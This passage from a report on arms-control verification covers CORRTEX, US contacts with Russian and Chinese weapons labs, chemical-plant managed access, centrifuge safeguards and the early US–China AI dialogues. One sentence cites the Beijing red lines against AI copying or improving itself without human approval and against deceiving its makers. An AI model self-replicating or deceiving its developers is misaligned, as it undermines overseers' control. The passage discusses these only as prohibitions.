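The constants in the formula came from past explosions of known yield, and the values the US government used were secret. Officials described the method as accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. But this figure was for a single type of wave and an uncalibrated test site. If *Z* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of *K*, combining them reduces the factor to *K* raised to the power 1/√*Z*. Two methods with a factor of 2 give 1.6, and three give 1.5. The Reagan administration expected a factor of 1.3 from CORRTEX.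 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismology would be about as accurate.

The Nevada test embarrassed the supporters of CORRTEX. According to press accounts cited by van der Vink and Paine, the cable measurements gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140, the planned yield. The State Department declared that the test complied with the treaty. One test can't show which method is better, and the cable's error was well within its stated uncertainty.

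Each side let the other see a great deal, though not how its device was built. Several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada. At Semipalatinsk, Americans stood beside the test canister before the crew lowered it into the ground. The Soviet Union also handed over the yields of five past tests and was willing to have them published, but the US government refused to release them. American officials and weapons scientists could therefore use Soviet data that university seismologists, who had worked on the same problem for years, were not allowed to see.

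The new protocol to the treaty allowed each country to measure the other's larger tests on site and to use seismic stations inside the other's territory. The treaty was ratified on 11 December 1990, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the experiment with making this possible. Van der Vink and Paine argue instead that seismology could have verified the treaty all along, and that opponents of a complete test ban promoted CORRTEX to gain time. CORRTEX cannot catch a secret test, because its cable has to be in place before the explosion. Paine worked for the NRDC and was not neutral, but a Pentagon official who had just left the Reagan administration described the same strategy in 1988. The Soviet Union held its last test seven weeks before ratification, and American teams never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion.

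The contacts between the scientists outlasted the experiment. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the project as the first chance for scientists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories to meet and work together. A few had met at Geneva in 1958, but they had only argued over data. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought getting to know the American physicists mattered more than the monitoring procedures. He later became Russia's minister of atomic energy, with the power to approve such meetings himself.

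### Visits to Russia after 1992

Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, first visited the two Russian weapons laboratories, including the former KB-11 at Sarov, in 1992. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, the laboratories were short of money, and the US government feared that nuclear materials or the people who understood them might end up elsewhere. Hecker recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia began working directly with the Russian laboratories to keep these materials secure.

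They also did basic research together, including fusion experiments driven by explosives. Hecker considers shared science the best way to begin, because it builds the trust needed for more sensitive subjects. It helped that the two sides were roughly equals. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715. Outside seismologists could not have done the work of protecting plutonium inside a weapons complex, which requires people who have handled plutonium and a host who will let them in.

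### China and the Cox Report

American weapons scientists had been trying to build similar ties with China for longer. The go-between was Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai who first visited Los Alamos in 1978. Even in China, few people knew how close he was to the country's weapons programme. In 1982 he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked for help with the coded locks that the United States had shared with the Soviet Union. Agnew, who was there as a private citizen and had no authority to agree, took the request to Washington. Officials turned it down, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, a decision Agnew thought short-sighted.

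The Chinese laboratories did not treat their visitors purely as scientists. Of the five Americans who toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites in 1990, three came from foreign intelligence analysis, and Hecker says the hosts knew it. When Hecker planned his own visit in 1994, Yang advised him by fax to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing." As a scientist he could deal directly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, but as an official he would have to go through the government.

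Hecker went as a scientist that October and found his hosts candid. The hosts discussed plans for maintaining their weapons without testing and said they wanted a few more tests before signing a test ban. The Americans concluded from this and earlier contacts that China kept its warheads safe mainly through careful handling rather than through their design. Hecker learned only later that the academy had carried out a nuclear test during the week of his visit.

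Washington approved an exchange between the laboratories, but an oversight group from six parts of the government, including the State and Defense departments, supervised the contacts and limited them to subjects such as guarding nuclear materials and verifying agreements. Both governments also brought in civilian institutes. The work led to a week-long demonstration of systems for protecting nuclear materials, held in Beijing in June 1998. Hecker complains that by then Los Alamos had lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists.

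The exchange ended in 1999. A US House committee under Christopher Cox had investigated Chinese access to American technology and concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced US warheads. Part of the evidence came from a Chinese informant who had approached the CIA in Taiwan in 1995. After *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, American agencies and Congress discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government broke off all relations with the US Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

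Hecker regards the report as badly overstated. He ran Los Alamos for most of the period and has its reputation to defend, so his view needs checking against others. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying, which had probably sped up its programme. But the panel thought China was more likely to have used the information in its own designs than to have copied American warheads. It also wanted a proper assessment of the value of the laboratory contacts before anyone abandoned them. Espionage was a real danger, but the panel's findings did not show that the exchange had caused it.

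Scientists on both sides wanted to resume working together but could not. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese academy, told Hecker that the general in charge required a letter from Washington stating that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, the head of the US nuclear weapons agency, favoured resuming contact, but he could get agreement only on "legal", not on "beneficial". The general insisted on both, partly because the Cox Report had led many Chinese to believe that their own weapons pioneers were thieves. Cooperation resumed mainly with China's civilian institutes.

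A university could still reach the weapons scientists. The Stanford political scientist John Lewis had kept his Chinese contacts throughout, and Hecker joined him at Stanford in 2005. Over the following years their workshops included analysts from the Beijing institute that does the theoretical work on Chinese warheads. Participants discussed nuclear terrorism, the tracing of nuclear materials and North Korea's programme, and both sides reported back to their governments. After 2013 China restricted its participants' foreign travel, so most of the meetings had to take place in China. Hecker briefed every US administration from George W. Bush to Joe Biden on North Korea but believes he had little effect on policy.

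### Ding's study of safety cooperation

Jeffrey Ding's study of successes and failures in nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz summarises, found that complex safety technology takes more trust to share. The Chinese case helps to explain why. An expert can explain the general idea of a coded lock in a lecture, but "one-point safety" is much harder to teach. A warhead is one-point safe if it will produce no significant nuclear explosion when its conventional explosive goes off at any single point. This depends on the warhead's design, so useful advice would require at least one side to discuss designs. Hecker's team suspected that Chinese warheads lacked this protection. The Chinese scientists were interested in working on weapon safety, but the US government never allowed the exchange to extend to it.

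Trust was probably not the only reason the Russian programme got further than the Chinese one. In the 1990s Washington urgently feared losing track of Russian nuclear materials, and Russian scientists had as much to teach as to learn. China had far less testing experience, so Americans could more easily see an exchange as a gift to a rising rival. Hecker's experience also suggests that trust grew out of working together. If so, a government that insists on trust first may never get it. Hatz notes that Ding's findings bear on proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI", a counterpart to the coded locks, which rivals could share easily only if they could explain the lock without revealing how the AI system worked.

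## 1980 to 2001: companies with trade secrets in arms control

The secrets that caused trouble between American and Chinese weapons scientists belonged to their governments. In three other negotiations, over chemical weapons, uranium enrichment and biological weapons, companies that risked losing trade secrets ran many of the plants inspectors would have to visit. Governments agreed on inspections for chemical weapons and uranium enrichment, but not for biological weapons. Commercial interest does not always keep experts out of arms control, but these cases differ in how much the companies stood to lose and how much their governments already knew.

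### How the chemical industry joined the talks

A treaty against chemical weapons had to involve industry because companies use many of the weapons' ingredients in ordinary products. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink, can be made into mustard gas in one step. Earlier arms control had hardly affected private firms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, opened two contractor-run plants, in Maryland and Utah, to Soviet inspectors. A chemical treaty would cover more than 25,000 plants around the world.

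American chemical companies had once opposed such agreements, as the Office of Technology Assessment recounts in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress. Part of the industry made poison gas in the First World War and then lobbied against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. By then, companies had learned from the public outcry over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam that military work could damage their reputations.

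The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90% of American chemical production capacity, began to support a complete ban on chemical weapons in 1978. Its members no longer made these weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They also wanted to help shape a treaty rather than have one imposed on them, and they knew that opposing it would look bad. Senior executives from ten companies met US officials regularly to discuss the negotiations. In 1990 one large manufacturer, Occidental, refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve gas.

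In September 1989 the Australian government brought diplomats and industry together in Canberra. About 400 people came, representing companies with about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity and governments, which Australia's prime minister numbered at 65 (Hawke 1989). Manufacturers had previously disagreed about inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, and the American, European, Japanese and Australian industries negotiated privately for months before agreeing on a joint pledge to support a ban. The pledge was not binding, but the conference led to an industry forum that met regularly in Geneva and advised the negotiators on how inspections would work in a real plant. Will Carpenter, who chaired the Chemical Manufacturers Association's working group, said the industry had been able "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what was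 technically sound.

Industry sometimes wanted more inspection than governments did. In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of every kind of plant that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients. The existing plan covered mainly plants that made listed chemicals, most of them in Western countries. The wider plan would have spread the burden to competitors elsewhere and made it riskier to hide weapons production in an ordinary factory. The US government liked the idea until it realised that inspectors might reach sensitive military sites, and then it pushed for narrower rules. According to a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, American negotiators often stressed trade secrets, although military and intelligence secrets caused much more difficulty. Carpenter sat on the study's advisory panel and the CMA's lawyer reviewed it, so it may be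 biased in the industry's favour.

### How to check a plant without learning its process

Negotiators used trial inspections to find out what a visitor could learn. Australia submitted a paper on one to the Geneva talks in June 1986, according to the archive CBW Events. The United States held its third at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, where the organisers told one member of the team, a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant, to act as a spy. In two and a half days, he learned enough from the equipment and records to save a competitor significant time and money. He had no inspection duties and less supervision than his colleagues, so a real inspector would have found spying harder.

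The treaty dealt with this risk through managed access, a set of rules that let a site hide secrets unrelated to what the inspectors are checking. It works roughly as follows at a plant that handles a "Schedule 2" chemical, which has some commercial uses but could fairly easily be used in a weapon.

1. The company tells its government how much of the chemical it made, processed or consumed. The government passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the international body that carries out the inspections.
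2. After a first visit, the OPCW and the government agree, with the company's help, which areas inspectors may enter, where they may take samples and which records they may read. Research laboratories and unrelated production lines can stay off limits.
3. The OPCW gives 48 hours' notice of a later inspection. Staff use the time to cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers and tape over gauges that show the temperature or pressure of a secret process.
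4. The inspectors look for signs of weapons production, such as corrosion-resistant reactors and unusually strong containment.
5. They take samples of what goes into the process and what comes out. If the secret is a catalyst, the company can refuse a sample from the middle of the process, where the catalyst would be. It can also ask for the analysis to take place on site and to show only whether chemicals covered by the treaty are present.
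6. They compare the raw materials consumed with the product made and shipped. If a plant used 100 tonnes of an ingredient and its output accounts for only 60, the company has to explain the other 40. The inspectors need quantities for this, but not the recipe or the names of customers.
7. If doubts remain, the company has to offer another way to settle them, such as more records or a walk through another part of the plant after staff have covered the equipment. A flat refusal would look suspicious.

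This works because the inspectors only need to know whether the plant is making weapons, and they can often establish that without learning how it makes a pesticide. But if a company made nerve gas and then a closely related pesticide in the same reactors, the results of an on-site analysis could be unclear. The inspectors may then send a sample to an outside laboratory, where the company has less control over what anyone learns from it.

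Industry also obtained rules on how the OPCW collects and protects information. The OPCW may ask only for the minimum it needs, and its staff must sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. A government can reject individual inspectors it does not trust. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that inspections would add only slightly to industrial spying, because a competitor could more easily bribe an employee. It saw the greatest danger for small firms that depended on a single process. Under American export law, some foreign inspectors would have needed a licence to inspect an American plant. Getting one could take six months, so Congress would have to make an exception for them.

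The CMA lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. In March 1997 its president said that senators acted surprised to hear support for it from the chemical industry "of all people", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Owners of smaller businesses complained about the treaty's burden at a hearing in April, shortly before the Senate approved it.

By the four tests of a credible speaker, the chemical executives were knowledgeable and could decide for themselves which of their secrets to reveal. They could not commit their industry, because each government had to pass laws to bind its companies. They had an obvious motive to exaggerate the danger to trade secrets, but trial inspections let governments check their claims.

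### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

Secrecy was harder to manage in uranium enrichment, because a centrifuge design could help both a business competitor and a country that wanted a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need a few per cent, and a bomb needs far more. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed, which raises the share only slightly, so a plant connects many centrifuges by pipes in a "cascade". An operator could rearrange the pipes and use the same machines to make material for a bomb.

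One of the main companies was Urenco, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up together. It was never purely private, and in 2013 its owners were still the British government, a Dutch company that held the Netherlands' third, and two German utilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). A former negotiator for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that IAEA inspectors were refused entry to Urenco's plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. From outside, they could not tell whether the plant was enriching uranium beyond the declared level. Walker (2017) writes in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that disputes over access had by then delayed a standard inspection method for more than a decade.

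In November 1980 the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia started the Hexapartite Safeguards Project to find a way to inspect centrifuge enrichment plants while protecting trade secrets. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, also took part. Company employees did some of the technical work. *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981) set out American options for inspecting a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. Its contributors came from Union Carbide, the contractor at Oak Ridge, and from three national laboratories, including Los Alamos.

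The group listed 290 combinations of instrument, location, purpose and degree of access, and judged 84 of them relevant and practicable. Merging similar ones left ten strategies to compare. At one extreme, inspectors would carry radiation detectors through the cascades every week or month. At the other, they would rely on detectors on the roof or behind openings in the wall and would rarely go inside. The group rejected the idea of having a plant worker carry a camera for the inspectors, because the operator could misrepresent where the pictures came from. It had not yet tested whether the remaining strategies would work.

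*Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) reports that after two and a half years, the project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascades. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes the inspections. Inspectors visit the cascade hall between 4 and 14 times a year and ask to enter within two hours of giving notice, which leaves little time to rearrange pipes. They compare the pipes with reference photographs, which stay at the plant in a container that both the IAEA and the national authorities have sealed. To detect highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA defines as at least 20% uranium-235, they can measure radiation from the pipes and wipe surfaces for traces. They do not need to see inside a centrifuge, where the most valuable secrets are.

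The worst arguments were between governments. Walker found in British, German and American records that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared the Dutch would make a separate agreement on Almelo with the inspectors. West Germany and Japan also disagreed with the United States about whether inspectors should look for undeclared materials and activities. The participants agreed on practical measures without settling that question.

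The project is only a partial test of whether private ownership keeps experts out of arms control, because governments owned much of the industry and had enrichment experts of their own. All six countries were also on the same side in the Cold War, so they did not have to explain a centrifuge plant to a Soviet delegation. The technical result is more useful for talks between rivals than the diplomacy is, because the engineers found things an inspector could measure in the pipes without learning how the machines worked.

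### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but set up no inspections. In 1995 negotiators began work on a protocol to strengthen it, and by 2001 their chairman, Tibor Tóth, had put together a 218-page compromise. It provided for visits to declared sites, some of which would belong to drug and biotechnology companies.

Drug companies had large investments to protect. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that new drugs reaching the market in the 1980s had taken an average of 12 years and $194 million each to develop. During the 1990s, the American drug makers' association, PhRMA, opposed routine visits because it feared they would expose its members' trade secrets, though it was more open to investigations of specific suspected violations.

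On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not support the protocol, even with changes (Washington File, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He argued mainly that the inspections would not work. Companies make the immediate ingredients of chemical weapons in a limited number of plants, which need recognisable equipment because the substances are toxic and corrosive, but almost any biological facility of some size could make weapons. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, possibly tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would see a random sample of sites drawn from an almost random sample, mostly in countries that were unlikely to cheat.

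Mahley also said that the protocol would expose American research on defences against biological weapons, the largest such programme any participant had described. He objected that some countries wanted to abolish existing export controls in return for accepting the protocol, and that parts of the text would make it hard to get the protocol through the Senate.

His commercial argument was that a plant's capacity could reveal the size of its market and that the layout of its equipment could reveal why it was efficient. A company would have to hide so much that it might appear guilty, and a competitor could exploit this by making false accusations. Managed access, which chemical companies had accepted as protection, could therefore damage an innocent firm.

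I doubt that the drug industry's objections decided the matter. *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001), an official news report from that day, named commercial information as one of three American worries, along with biodefence and export controls. A government concerned mainly about trade secrets would have asked for stronger protection of them, but Mahley said that no change could save the text. He also said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information. The chemical talks had shown that American officials could stress trade secrets when military secrets were the bigger problem, and biodefence may have been the bigger problem here.

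Industry may still have influenced the outcome indirectly. The text already included protections that the United States had demanded. These probably made the visits less useful, which then became a reason to reject them. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) called the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". But the talks might have failed even without the US rejection, since some governments were refusing to agree to any text until they got what they wanted.

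### Which of these conditions AI companies meet

The Chemical Manufacturers Association made the chemical industry easier to consult because it represented most of the industry. The drug makers also had a strong association, but it opposed routine visits. An association passes on what its members want, so it helps negotiators only if the members want an agreement. AI companies have industry bodies, but none represents most frontier developers in both the United States and China. A shared association may matter less for AI than it did for chemicals, because a government can talk to a handful of AI companies one by one.

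The companies' stake in the banned product explains more. American chemical firms fought the Geneva Protocol soon after they had been making poison gas, and supported a much stricter treaty once they had stopped. Urenco sold enriched uranium, which inspectors came to check, but its customers wanted uranium enriched to a few per cent and the inspectors were looking mainly for uranium enriched to 20% or more, so it could accept a ban on the dangerous product and stay in business. Having no stake in the banned product was not always enough, because drug companies did not support inspections even though they did not sell biological weapons.

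AI companies are in a weaker position on this point because frontier AI is their main product. How much that matters depends on the subject of the talks. A company would lose few customers by agreeing that its models must not help anyone make nerve gas, but it would lose far more from a limit on how capable its models could become. Hacking, for example, falls in between, because a model that can find a security flaw for a system's owner can also find it for an attacker. No measurement separates the two uses as clearly as the share of uranium-235 separates reactor fuel from highly enriched uranium.

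In all three cases, governments stayed in charge of the negotiations and companies advised them. The US–China dialogue on AI is also between governments, so it formally meets this condition. But the governments in the earlier cases had their own weapons programmes or enrichment experts, so they could judge much of what companies told them, whereas CAISI depends on AI companies' cooperation. A mock inspection like the one at Luling could reduce that dependence. A government could ask an engineer from one AI company to observe a safety test at another, then report how many of the second company's secrets the engineer had worked out.

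## 2023 and 2024: who came to the first US–China talks on AI

In July 2023, staff from three AI companies met Chinese experts in Geneva to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, and they met again in October. The *Financial Times* first made the meetings public in January 2024, relying largely on unnamed sources. Public knowledge of who attended still comes from that report and other outlets' summaries of it.

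OpenAI and Anthropic from the United States and Cohere from Canada sent scientists and policy experts to the talks, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. The headline is misleading, because the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University in Beijing and other state-backed institutions. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024) adds that the Chinese developers ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, and that Google DeepMind was briefed but did not attend either. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that specialises in conflict regions such as the Middle East, convened the talks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*.

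The American, British and Chinese governments reportedly knew about the meetings. Firstpost writes that their officials gave "support", while Il Sole 24 Ore says only that the organisers briefed them beforehand. Both accounts come from one unnamed negotiator, and neither outlet reports that an official attended.

The summaries name no delegates from either side, and the three companies and Tsinghua declined to comment, so it is unclear whether the companies sent people who had built or tested their best models. Some of the Tsinghua delegates may also have had company jobs. Tang Jie, for example, is a Tsinghua professor and the chief scientist of the AI company Zhipu, though nothing suggests he was in Geneva.

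The participants discussed misinformation, threats to social cohesion and investment in safety research, and they planned further meetings. They are not known to have published an agreed text. DailyAI quotes one participant who thought international safety standards were impossible "without agreement between this set of actors". If that is right, the absence of the largest Chinese developers was a serious gap.

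### Kissinger and Allison's proposal

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison published their case for involving AI scientists in October 2023, the month of the second Geneva meeting. In the essay, available on Kissinger's website, they urged Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to meet privately. Each would explain how he judged the risks of AI and what he was doing to prevent catastrophic uses and keep his country's companies from exporting risks. The presidents would then create an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists and others who had thought about the consequences of AI. Its members would be known for judgement and fairness and, as in Track II talks, would not have formal endorsement from their governments.

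Kissinger and Allison based their argument on the speed of AI as well as the companies' lead in knowledge. Arms control had taken decades, and they believed AI was moving too fast for lengthy negotiations. A standing group of scientists could at least keep the two leaders informed. Under their plan, scientists building large models would later talk to members of new national commissions on AI, and governments would negotiate an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

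Kissinger and Allison's reasoning implies, though they never wrote it, that company employees should sit in the advisory group, because a group without them would lack the knowledge it was meant to supply. Including them conflicts with the two men's warning that AI companies give national interests too little weight. A company scientist chosen for fairness might have to recommend something that would cost his or her employer money. Kissinger and Allison had spent two years discussing AI with technology leaders, and they praised the companies' sense of responsibility, which may explain why they did not address this problem.

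The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* raised a different objection. It doubted that Washington could persuade Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while enforcing the restrictions it had placed on advanced chip exports to China in October 2022. This objection applies to official talks as much as to a group of scientists, and China did protest against the restrictions when the two governments met in May 2024.

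*Topics for Track IIs*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describes two risks of involving experts. They might spread know-how for building AI systems with greater offensive or military uses, or unintentionally reveal what their side's systems can do. Both risks grow with the expert's knowledge. A professor who works only with public models has little to leak, but a company researcher could leak something by answering a follow-up question too fully. IAPS's October 2023 guide for organisers, *International AI safety dialogues*, still focused on meetings without government representatives where most participants would have a technical background in AI.

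### Who signed the scientists' statements

The International Dialogues on AI Safety came closest to what Kissinger and Allison had in mind, though no president created them. Four professors convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints the resulting statement with 19 signatures. Thirteen signatories held posts at universities or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and most of the others came from non-profit research groups. None of the 19 listed a current job at a frontier AI company, although Zhang had been president of Baidu.

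These scientists wanted governments to require developers of the most capable models to register those models and submit to independent audits. They also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

Company staff signed the second statement, in Beijing in March 2024, but only from the Chinese side. The website of the International Dialogues on AI Safety marks 25 people as signatories. Fifteen had academic posts and four came from business:

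- Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu
- Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance
- Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI, a smaller Chinese AI company
- Tian Suning, an investor who chairs the software group AsiaInfo

These counts are approximate because the website has updated some people's jobs since they signed. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, counted 24 signatories at the time and mentioned British government officials, whom the website does not identify.

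Under the red lines in the Beijing statement, AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval, deceive its makers or help to build weapons of mass destruction. Concordia AI thought it notable that Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance had signed, since neither had previously expressed much concern about such risks. But it pointed out that the statement was not binding, so the two companies had not committed to anything.

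The scientists also had access to senior people in government and industry. One signatory, Fu Ying, had been China's vice-minister of foreign affairs, and on the second day the group met senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, but the announcement does not name the officials or indicate that they agreed to act on it.

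Researchers from frontier companies in both countries finally signed the same text in Venice in September 2024. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie of Zhipu, both also professors, were the two company researchers among the 33 signatories. According to a *New York Times* report by Tobin, the group wanted countries to be able to warn each other of risks without making companies or researchers share proprietary information with competitors. Each country would have an authority that registers its AI systems, and the authorities would agree on red lines and warning signs. This resembles the arrangement for chemical plants, where a company reports to its own government first.

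Chinese companies sometimes worked with American ones. On 6 September, during the Venice meeting, Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu announced new security standards for language models together with Microsoft, Google and Meta, according to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*. They worked through the Geneva-based World Digital Technology Academy. Fewer Chinese companies made promises about extreme risks. Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to join OpenAI, Anthropic and others in voluntary safety commitments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

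### Former officials and policy scholars

Most participants in the longer-running unofficial talks had experience in government, the armed forces or foreign policy. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019 and had held nine rounds by February 2024. Two private foundations paid for the meetings, which took place in neutral countries.

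Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 members of the Chinese team and adds that a few others preferred to stay anonymous. Most of the 17 are scholars of international relations or security, and two are retired senior colonels. Only one, Liu Wei, runs a technical laboratory, which studies how people interact with computers. None of the 17 works for an AI company. On the American side, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes the participants as "national security technology experts".

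Such people could do useful work on military AI. Tsinghua's experts proposed 64 terms for a shared glossary, and the Americans proposed 42. By February 2023, the two sides had jointly interpreted 25 terms. In Munich a year later, they went through the first six, including "autonomy" and "lethality". They compared each government's published definitions without trying to write a common one. They also agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

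Another group met in Thailand in May 2024. Its American members included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, he and an unnamed former official describe how the group had used invented accidents to test general principles. In one exercise, an AI weapon belonging to "Green-Land" killed a pilot from "Blue-Land". The participants realised that neither country would believe the other's algorithm had made a mistake unless the other could show how carefully it had tested the weapon. They then drafted standards for testing military AI and for investigating accidents, which the Americans hoped to finalise in Thailand.

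The Americans met Pentagon officials before they left and planned to see them again on their return. The unnamed official assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, but did not mind because they wanted their message to reach Beijing. A company researcher who knew trade secrets would have more reason to worry. The group also planned to discuss generative AI and chemical and biological weapons, a subject on which it would learn more from AI companies' own tests than from experience of commanding troops.

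Company representatives regularly joined former officials and academics in one dialogue, on the digital economy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private American organisation, organised it with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Admiral Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, led the American team. In Suzhou in December 2023, the participants discussed AI, data and financial services, and semiconductors (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement*, 2024). They met again in Washington in October 2024 (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement*, 2025). The organisers sent the agreed recommendations to both governments. The National Committee describes the company representatives as coming from "different sectors", so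 their presence does not show that frontier AI developers took part.

Sun Chenghao, a member of Tsinghua's team in the Brookings dialogue, publicly criticized the mix of participants. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) wrote that most participants in recent unofficial talks on AI came from foreign policy or the military, and that few came from industry. They argued that scientists and company experts could identify safety problems earlier and turn the discussion from political disputes to matters such as testing methods. They probably expected too much of scientists' neutrality, since the experts who met in Geneva in 1959 split along national lines even though they were discussing technical questions.

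### The official talks of 14 May 2024

At their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, Biden and Xi agreed to bring together what the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) calls "government experts" on the risks of advanced AI. That wording largely explains why no company is known to have taken part when the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024. About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a hotel, according to a Bloomberg story in The Japan Times.

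Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. It also included officials from the Commerce Department, where the forerunner of CAISI had recently started work. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

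Two years later, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) gave a widely shared explanation of why the meeting achieved so little: the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese had brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment and organises unofficial talks, does not say how he knows this.

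The Chinese account supports part of his explanation. In the foreign ministry's summary, which Geopolitechs translated, China took a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure in AI and called for the United Nations to take the lead in governing the technology. But four of the six Chinese bodies that took part dealt with science, industry, planning or the internet, and the ministry described the exchange as professional and constructive. Neither government published a full list of delegates, so Singer may be right about the individuals, but the agencies that sent them do not fit his contrast well. The Americans also had a political complaint, about China's misuse of AI.

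The two governments issued separate summaries and no joint one. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted observers who blamed Washington for treating AI as a field of competition. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reported that the governments later agreed to arrange a second round. The next official dialogue did not take place until 2026, under another American president.

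### Attendance compared

In the table, "none named" means that no public account identifies such a person, though one may still have attended. For the scientists' dialogues, the entries on companies and institutions are based on the signatures.

| Meeting | Company staff | Scientists from Chinese state-affiliated institutions | Officials | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, July and October 2023 (press reports only) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere | Tsinghua and other institutions, no names | Three governments informed, none reported present | Plans for more talks |
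| Scientists' dialogue, Ditchley Park, October 2023 | None from frontier companies | Tsinghua, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Beijing Academy of AI | No serving US or Chinese officials named | Statement with 19 signatures |
| Digital economy dialogue, Suzhou, December 2023, and Washington, October 2024 | Representatives of various industries | Academics took part | Former officials | Recommendations sent to both governments |
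| Brookings–Tsinghua, ninth round, Munich, February 2024 | None named | Mainly policy scholars | Retired Chinese officers on the team | Comparison of six military AI terms |
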